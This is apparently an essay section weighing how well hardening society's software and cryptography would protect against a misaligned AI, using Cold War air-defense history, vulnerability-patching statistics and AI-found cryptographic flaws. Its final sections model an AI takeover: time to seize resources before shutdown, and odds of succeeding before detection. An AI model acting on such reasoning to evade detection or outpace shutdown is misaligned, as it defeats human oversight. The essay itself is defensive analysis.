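Using several kinds of defense at once helps if they fail independently. Ee and colleagues describe an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence. The aircraft's breakup and the fall defeated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion. If four mechanisms each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. If one event disables three of them, the chance that all four fail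 rises to 1 in 10, and an intelligent attacker would look for such an event.

Some people expect a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", to shock governments into acting. History partly supports them. The first Soviet atomic test freed money for radars within weeks, and Sputnik did the same for BMEWS, but the first BMEWS station still took more than three years to open. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the website LessWrong, concludes that there may be no event early and clear enough to bring an adequate response, so governments should not wait for one.

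### AI finds software flaws faster than people fix them

Software security gives us the best current evidence on lead times, because both attackers and defenders use AI and outsiders can count some of the results. The attackers are still people, so these counts are better evidence of how fast defenders work than of how a misaligned AI would behave.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help organizations find and repair flaws in important software. It publishes a ledger of flaws in open-source programs, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the totals as of 2 November:

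| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Valid, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 percent of the valid flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, whose researcher Patrick Garrity is a persistent critic of the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before 2 November.

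At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to fix the 4,866 outstanding flaws. But many repairs are probably missing from the ledger. Garrity found 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the same numbers, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the project to repair their own software, and that the ledger leaves those repairs out. The true share of flaws fixed is higher than 4 percent, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

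The delay starts before a maintainer sees a report. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The review matters because many reports are wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. Maintainers could learn to ignore AI reports, just as the crews of the DEW Line learned to ignore a radar that raised too many false alarms.

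Speeding up one step helps only as much as that step contributed to the delay. Suppose people need 60 days to find a flaw and another 90 to check it, repair it and install the repair. An AI that finds the flaw instantly cuts the total from 150 days to 90. To get below 90, defenders have to speed up the later steps too. Similarly, faster computer production in 1956 would not have opened the first SAGE center any sooner, because the master program was late.

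### Three days or nine months

Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organizations take a median of 87 days after disclosure to repair a flaw that attackers are known to use. The data end in February 2026, so the figure may have changed since.

Estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw differ widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 gives an average of three days for serious flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, uses the US government's catalog of exploited flaws to calculate a median of 272 days. In the timing model, an organization that needs 87 days is 84 days late by Rapid7's figure and 185 days early by Heaton's.

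Both figures are skewed. Rapid7 counted only 43 flaws that attackers began to use in one quarter. Heaton counted 1,656, but the government started its catalog in November 2021, so an older flaw shows a long gap however soon attackers first used it. Heaton found that attackers had used 13 percent of the flaws by the day of publication. An organization that takes three months to repair a flaw will therefore be too late for some of the most dangerous ones, but its repairs still protect it from the many attackers who use old flaws.

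So far, AI has changed how people find flaws much more than how they attack. Rapid7 found that 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked described AI playing an operational role, with people still choosing the targets. Attackers have used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding.

Defenders also have a head start, because the strongest models can't be freely downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability, down from six to ten. If defenders used a new model to find a flaw on the day of its release and then took 87 days to install the repair, they would finish one to four months before attackers had a comparable model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using the gap this way. Defenders would have no head start if the attacker were the newest model itself, the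 case that most concerns people worried about misalignment.

The US government has tried to shorten the later steps. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and decides which to repair first. The order also created a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release their most capable models. That is enough time to warn the owners of vital systems, but only about a third of the median repair time.

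### Replacing weak cryptography

Defenders have moved faster in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for signing digital messages. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the attack halved HAWK's key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find.

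Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and breaking an n-bit key takes about 2ⁿ steps. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key reduces the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

The failure did little damage because nobody had put HAWK into service. NIST runs its competition to expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them. The Air Force, by contrast, ordered computers for SAGE before it had tested the first centers.

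On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, jointly announced a more serious discovery. They said that while testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their deadline for switching their own systems to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

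If "several years" meant three, the companies cut their lead time from about 36 months to seven at most. Against a threat that changes every 24 months, a defense that takes 36 months arrives 12 months late, while one that takes seven or less gives at least 17 months of service. The companies could move this quickly because replacements already existed. NIST began looking for them in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The replacements, which researchers developed to resist quantum computers, also happen to avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found.

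Other organizations may take longer to switch than the two AI companies, which have unusually skilled staff and control most of their own software. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST is considering earlier dates for retiring older cryptographic methods. It also quotes former officials who think the government is preparing for uncertainty more than reacting to a break. Outsiders cannot judge how urgent the switch is, because the companies are keeping their methods secret.

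The new standards may need replacing too. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of them. The standards remain secure, and the attack is far from practical. Still, engineers have good reason to build systems that let them swap one cryptographic method for another without redesigning everything. That would help against any weakness found later.

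### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

In several ways an AI would be a harder opponent than the Soviet missile force. RAND forecast the missile threat in 1953 and got the date right. AI progress has been harder to predict, and Generous and colleagues give protein folding as an example. Between 1994 and 2016, prediction accuracy for the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, scientists would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy the AI system AlphaFold reached in 2020. Forecasters could easily expect a new AI method too late, unlike American forecasters in the 1950s, who usually expected Soviet bombers too early.

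The Soviets also took almost three years after their first missile flight to get launchers working, and the United States could photograph those launchers. A software attack has no launch sites and may be ready to use as soon as a person or an AI has written it.

Deterrence may be the largest difference. The bomber defenses could be partial because SAC's threat of retaliation also discouraged an attack. Generous and colleagues doubt that such a threat would work against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an opponent that understands the threat, weighs the consequences and wants to avoid punishment, and such an AI might not share those motives. A weak defense would then have to protect people without the help of a deterrent.

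Finally, an AI might know its opponents' plans. Soviet officers could read American newspapers, but AI systems learn from enormous amounts of public text, including discussions of how to defend against AI. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans and call for more secrecy. But with more secrecy, fewer people can check whether the plans are any good.

Other differences favor defenders against AI. Western Electric had to move about 460,000 tons of cargo to build the DEW Line, while a software repair can reach millions of computers in a day. Defenders can also use AI to write the repair, test it and look for the next flaw. These advantages help least with physical defenses, since a utility that wants spare transformers still has to wait for a factory to make them.

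Developers can also test an AI before it is in a position to attack anyone, which the Air Force could never do with a Soviet bomber. They can retrain, restrict or withhold it. Hardening society therefore competes for money and attention with work on the AI itself, as air defense competed with SAC.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in disaster, thinks aligning AI should take priority over building defenses against it. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of criticism by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, he writes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. He accepts that the right balance between stopping attackers and protecting their targets varies from case to case. For superintelligence, meaning AI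 far more capable than people, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful systems at any time are aligned.

### Whether hardening could matter in a fast takeover

Suppose a misaligned AI needs a certain number of days to gain control of enough computers, money and weapons that nobody can stop it, and people need 30 days to notice and shut it down. Hardening adds days to the AI's task. If the AI would otherwise need 25 days, adding 10 gives people enough time to stop it. If it would otherwise need two, adding 10 doesn't change the outcome, because the AI would still finish 18 days before people could shut it down.

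People who expect a very fast AI takeover have a strong argument against relying on hardening. An AI that thinks much faster than people and plans the whole operation before its first visible move might leave defenders almost no time between warning and defeat. They would also have to protect every route, because the AI could succeed through any one they overlooked.

The opposing case is that hardening forces an attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt may give it away. Take an AI whose attempts fail half the time, with a 20 percent chance that people notice each failure and stop it. Its chance of succeeding before anyone notices is:

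0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 83 percent

If hardening makes 95 percent of its attempts fail, the chance falls to:

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 21 percent

If people don't notice the failures in time to act, the AI eventually succeeds in both cases. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a capable AI would learn from its failures. Still, the calculation shows why hardening achieves little without detection and a quick response.

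Responding faster can help more than delaying the attacker longer. SAC couldn't slow down a missile, so it kept crews on alert to cut its own response time. Generous and colleagues similarly recommend having trained teams and equipment in place before an AI escapes human control. Such teams would be useful against many kinds of attack, but only if they could act in the time the AI left them.

The other option is to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would leave more than 13 years, longer than SAGE took from decision to full operation. A delay gives defenders more time to prepare for every method of attack, including ones they have not thought of, but governments and companies would have to keep to it throughout.
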